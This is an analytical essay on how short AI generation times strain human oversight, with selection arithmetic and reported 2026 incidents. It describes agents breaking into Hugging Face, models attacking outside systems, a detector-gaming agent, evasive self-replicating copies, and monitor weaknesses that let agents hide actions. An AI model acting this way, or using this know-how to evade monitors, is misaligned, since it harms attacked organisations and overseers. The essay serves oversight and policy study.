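Growth here is the average logarithm of the growth factor. When AI generations are shorter, more of them fit into a human generation. So any AI population that can grow without people will meet this condition if its generations are short enough and its growth per generation doesn't fall. An AI population that can't restore itself never meets it, however short its generations are. Lo and Zhao prove that such a population can't drive human numbers to zero if it recovers only when there are enough people to restore it.

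### How a breeder could lose a fast-breeding population

A breeder can keep control of a population even when its generations are very short, as long as nothing reproduces until the breeder picks it. Breeders who see something worrying can stop picking parents, and the population will stay as it is while they investigate.

Short generations even help a breeder remove an unwanted trait. Suppose half the population has the trait, and the breeder allows those individuals 10% fewer offspring than the rest. The share with the trait falls to 1% after 44 generations, which takes 22 years with six-month generations and about six weeks with daily ones.

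This protection requires the breeder to make every choice, which takes more labor as the number of candidates grows. If a person needs ten minutes to review a candidate, reviewing 100 a day takes nearly 17 hours of work, and reviewing 10,000 a day takes more than 200 full-time reviewers. A company that wants short generations therefore has a strong reason to have an AI system choose instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine already selects parent agents automatically. Boudry still counts this as breeding because people designed the tests that determine which agents reproduce. That seems right so far, but it wouldn't be if AI systems also wrote the tests and nobody checked them.

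Rana and Singh list five properties that regulators could check for in an AI system:

- It can create new copies or instances.
- Changes to it persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting or further training.
- Some pressure selects among the variants.
- It has access to tools or outside systems.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has some form of all five items on the list, although people run it and set its tests. Regulators could therefore use the list to tell whether a system can evolve, but they would still have to ask who controls the selection.

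A breeder who has the final say can still choose badly by relying on a flawed score. Müller and colleagues replied to Boudry in July 2026 that tests of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that they measure behaviour rather than its inner causes, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a test with 1,000 cases has about a 10% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 cases, which would be harder to run if each generation lasted a day instead of six months.

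Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but he notes that breeders judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. However, breeders didn't make dogs better at passing tests by selecting them for solving problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that got a perfect score by deleting the evidence its detector used came from a breeding process that its makers controlled, but their score rewarded the wrong thing.

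People lose the most control over which AI systems reproduce when the systems can copy themselves without permission. Boudry expects this to happen at some point, through an accident or a malicious release, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting down feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but concedes that early humans drove several large animal species to extinction.

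Trying to remove feral copies would itself select among them. Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect control favours whatever helps a system escape that control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The growth formula for replicators shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose ordinary copies last ten days before someone removes them, while an evasive variant lasts 20. All else equal, the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies grows by about 5% a day, and the variant goes from one copy in 1,000 to half the population in about 138 days. If defenders then halve the life of ordinary copies to five days but remove evasive ones no faster than before, the same rise takes about 46 days.

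Faster copying wouldn't shorten either period, because selection here depends on how quickly copies are removed. But it would produce more new copies, giving an evasive variant more chances to appear. Defenders could prevent evasive copies from taking over by removing them as quickly as ordinary ones, but they would have to find them first.

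## Can oversight keep up when generations shorten?

Defenders have to find an evasive copy before they can remove it, and developers have to notice an unwanted trait in their models before they can train it out. The oversight delay is the time people need to notice an unwanted change, decide what to do and act. Dividing it by the generation time gives the number of generations that pass in the meantime:

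generations before anyone acts = oversight delay ÷ generation time

Suppose the delay is 90 days, and a variant that leaves 10% more offspring than its rival starts as 1 in 1,000 of the population. With 30-day generations, three generations pass before anyone acts, and by the odds formula the variant reaches only 0.13% of the population. With one-day generations, 90 pass and the variant reaches 84%. After the same delay, overseers facing daily generations have to replace most of the population instead of removing a rare variant.

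Because the rise is steep, a shorter delay can help a great deal. If people acted after 45 days instead of 90, the variant with daily generations would have reached only 7%.

### How long people took in 2026

Some incidents in 2026 are dated clearly enough to show how long detection takes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* puts OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

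The behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The title of the Axios report indicates that OpenAI also saw warning signs weeks beforehand. So at least some of the delay came after people had begun to notice a problem.

Anthropic took much longer, seven months, to identify one incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations' systems during a test that should have had no internet access. By the time Anthropic identified this in August, it had released the finished Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, though release dates are a poor measure of how many generations passed.

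Anthropic's first search missed the January incident partly because the company wanted to disclose three other break-ins quickly. It had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out some tests that also had internet access. The incident surfaced while staff were gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic also had to revise its first explanation, that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. On closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

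More cases may have gone unnoticed for a while. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), citing Euronews, says that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked government websites in the United States and Australia.

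These delays in noticing incidents give a rough idea of how long people might take to notice an unwanted trait. They aren't evidence of selection, and nothing published suggests that a model gained more copies or successors by breaking into a system. The table shows how far the variant with the 10% advantage would spread in the same time, again starting from 1 in 1,000.

| Delay | 30-day generations | One-day generations | One-hour generations |
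|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days (Hugging Face attack) | 0.1% | 0.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 90 days (the example above) | 0.13% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| About 7 months (Anthropic's January incident) | 0.2% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

None of these delays would do much harm if a generation took a month, but if it took an hour, and the advantage really arose again each hour, even the shortest delay would be far too long.

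Investigating an incident also takes time. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation initially runs for eight weeks. If a similar investigation started when a trait stood at 1%, daily generations would raise it to 68% before the investigators finished, unless the developer stopped making new versions.

### Faster alarms

The July delay happened under a monitoring system that OpenAI has since replaced. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the new system. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models review its reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can then read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person.

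OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through this system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The replay was a fairly easy test, since the engineers already knew what the agents had done. A live case in September is better evidence. When a model in training got onto the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

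According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI can now halt its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

Eighteen minutes is less than a third of even a one-hour generation. If people could spot and stop every unwanted trait as quickly as OpenAI spotted the September breach, shorter generations would pose little problem.

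Automation also lets people check far more material. After the January case came to light, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 working years to review those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

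However, the monitors have gaps. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Monitoring a training run is one of the tasks that AI agents do best without help, but OpenAI estimates their success rate at 79%, so about a fifth of such tasks still go wrong or need a person.

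Research into better oversight might speed up as well. In the April 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents outdid two human researchers on an oversight problem, how to supervise a stronger model with a weaker one. The scoring scale ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in computing power, or roughly $23 an hour.

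Ten agents sharing the 800 hours equally would finish in a little over three days. Despite its limits, the experiment suggests that AI can speed up the search for oversight methods once people have decided how to measure success, though making that decision is often the harder part.

### Noticing a slow change

An alarm can detect a single event, such as a model reaching the internet, but a trait may spread by selection without any such event. If each version of a chatbot flatters its users slightly more than the last, every conversation can look harmless, so people have to compare versions to see the trend.

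Testers need a lot of data to detect a variant's spread within one generation. Suppose a variant makes up 1% of the population and has a 10% advantage, so it makes up about 1.1% a generation later. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, testers would have to check about 170,000 cases in each generation. If they wait ten generations, the variant reaches 2.6%, and about 1,100 cases in each of the two samples are enough.

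So part of the delay is a number of generations, and it shrinks in days when generations get shorter. The part that people spend deciding and acting does not:

generations before anyone acts = generations needed to see the trend + (time to decide and act ÷ generation time)

A variant that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs about 25 generations to reach 1%, and testers need another ten to see the trend. If people then take 30 days to respond, a variant with monthly generations goes through one more and is still at 3%, while one with daily generations goes through 30 more and reaches 33%. If people could respond within two days, the variant with daily generations would be at about 3%. Automated tests are therefore not enough unless someone is also ready to act on the results.

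The example also assumes that testers know which trait to measure. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal the behaviour behind its incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

### When the overseer shares the fault

The obvious choice for monitoring thousands of AI agents is another AI system, often one from the same model lineage. If both have inherited the same fault, the monitor may not flag it as a fault.

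Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of harmful changes get past all three. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a fault that all three share, just over 5% get past, about fifty times as many. Adding a fourth monitor with the same fault would hardly help.

Anthropic saw something similar when it tested its new monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event missed this case. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors judged from this reasoning that nothing real was being harmed. The same monitors caught the other two incidents, and Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action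 before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

The fault also seems to recur in later models, though less often. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to real situations, and it could not find a single root cause in training.

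A monitor can still be useful when it shares weights with the model it oversees. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results that the original had received, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the systems were real, so much of the original's error must have come from the reasoning it had built up during the task. It may therefore help to have some monitors judge the evidence without seeing that reasoning.

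Other differences between the overseer and the overseen could help. OpenAI's probes examine internal activity, so a persuasive argument written by the model doesn't directly affect them. A monitor from another developer should share fewer inherited faults with the model it oversees, although models trained on similar data may still have some in common. People also differ from the models they oversee, and preparing records for an outside organisation brought Anthropic's January incident to light.

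Lo and Zhao conclude from their model of evaluators with the wrong target that independent evaluation has to keep pace with autonomous AI development. Even an overseer that improves as quickly as the systems it oversees will miss the same things they do if it inherits their mistakes.

### Making the next generation wait

Oversight can be slower than the systems it oversees if each new generation needs approval to begin. A new model needs many chips, and in a leading company people decide who gets them. If every generation had to wait for a 90-day review, generations would last at least 90 days, and reviewers would have a chance to act before an unwanted change spread through dozens of generations.

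OpenAI stopped work in this way twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). After the breach in September, it paused training of its most capable models. During that pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed previously unknown flaws they found. According to The Straits Times, training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

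The pauses show that a company can interrupt its own cycle when it wants to. But both came after people had noticed an incident. Pausing one model also doesn't necessarily slow the others, as the shift of chips away from Astra in August showed.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed permanently requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it, whether or not anyone had raised an alarm. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI models are hard to analyse so rigorously.

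The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The guidelines recommended an alert that could automatically pause a training run and call someone in.

OpenAI had begun to use safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it has held back.

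A fault that the reviewers miss in such a review passes into the next generation with their approval, and they may keep missing it if they use the same test every time.

Outsiders learn how long developers hold models back mostly from unusual cases. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. The company's more recent releases haven't obviously slowed. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. The last five gaps in the table of releases up to June averaged 62 days. These dates don't show how long either model spent in testing.

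### The pacing proposals

Amodei wants the law to require waiting times. In an essay on 30 November, he said that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

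Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work can start at once. Amodei proposed a law requiring a longer wait, about 60 to 90 days, for any significantly more powerful model. According to UA.News, a government agency could extend that wait considerably, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.

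The next table shows how much time such waits would add to selection if they applied to every generation. It counts only the waiting time over the 121 generations that a variant with a 10% advantage needs to go from 1 in 1,000 to 99%.

| Wait between generations | Most generations in a year | Time for 121 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 4 months |
| 14 days | 26 | 4.6 years |
| 60 days | 6 | 20 years |
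| 90 days | 4 | 30 years |

Even the 14-day wait would greatly slow a lineage that would otherwise produce a new generation every day, but the waits apply only to strong new models, which already take months to build. A developer could still make a small update to an existing model every few days, or let an agent rewrite the program around it every night. These are the generations that can become very short, and the proposal as reported would not apply to most of them.

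The delay is also only partial. Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. However, dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm any of this. The company set the original date, decides when the security work is good enough, and decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because its investor prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

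Embedded evaluators are meant to address this kind of objection. They are independent experts who work inside a company with the same access as its employees, much as banking supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. They can notice a problem without waiting for the company to publish a report. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote in December that neither company had given evaluators the same access as employees. One reason is that the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

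On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested a different limit, under which a company would have to show it could manage the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

OpenAI proposes measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that perplexity measures only pre-training and that scores depend on how text is divided into tokens. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity on OpenAI's own figures, although they came out almost three years apart and most of the improvement between them came from training after pre-training. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss many generations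 of change.

None of these plans would bind a company that had not signed up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wants a law because a careful company that waits too long could be overtaken by one that doesn't wait.

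Passing laws also takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If a law took two years to pass, four generations would go by if each lasted six months, or 730 if each lasted a day. A law passed early enough could still impose waiting periods on later generations, so the legislature wouldn't have to react to each one. At the start of December 2026, the legal waiting period and OpenAI's capability levels were still proposals, while Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's safety reviews were voluntary.

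### Copies that need no permission

All of these measures depend on control over the chips or the weights. OpenAI can stop a research model within 35 seconds because it controls the machines that run it. Anyone else with the weights and enough computing power can start a copy, retrain it or rewrite its agent program without asking the developer. A safety review would not delay them, and an evaluator embedded at the developer would not see what they did.

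Open-weight models are already in this position. A closed model could join them if someone stole its weights or if the model copied them to outside machines. The other measures therefore work only if the weights are protected before they get out, since protection can't recall them afterwards. Protecting weights was one of the main reasons for Anthropic's delay. According to UA.News, the company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make theft harder.

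When agents run outside the developer's control, as in the ecosystem scenario, the delay in stopping them depends on whoever owns the machines. Hugging Face ended the July attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But the article also says the agents had been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. Other owners may have no security staff.

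In Mandiant's report, the median time to notice an intrusion was ten days. If owners take that long to notice a copy, and copying takes an hour, there is time for 240 rounds. If each copy saved changes to its own notes or code and passed them on, 240 rounds would be enough for a variant with a 10% advantage to take over the population, as long as there were machines left to spread to. If finding each new machine took five days, there would be time for only two rounds.
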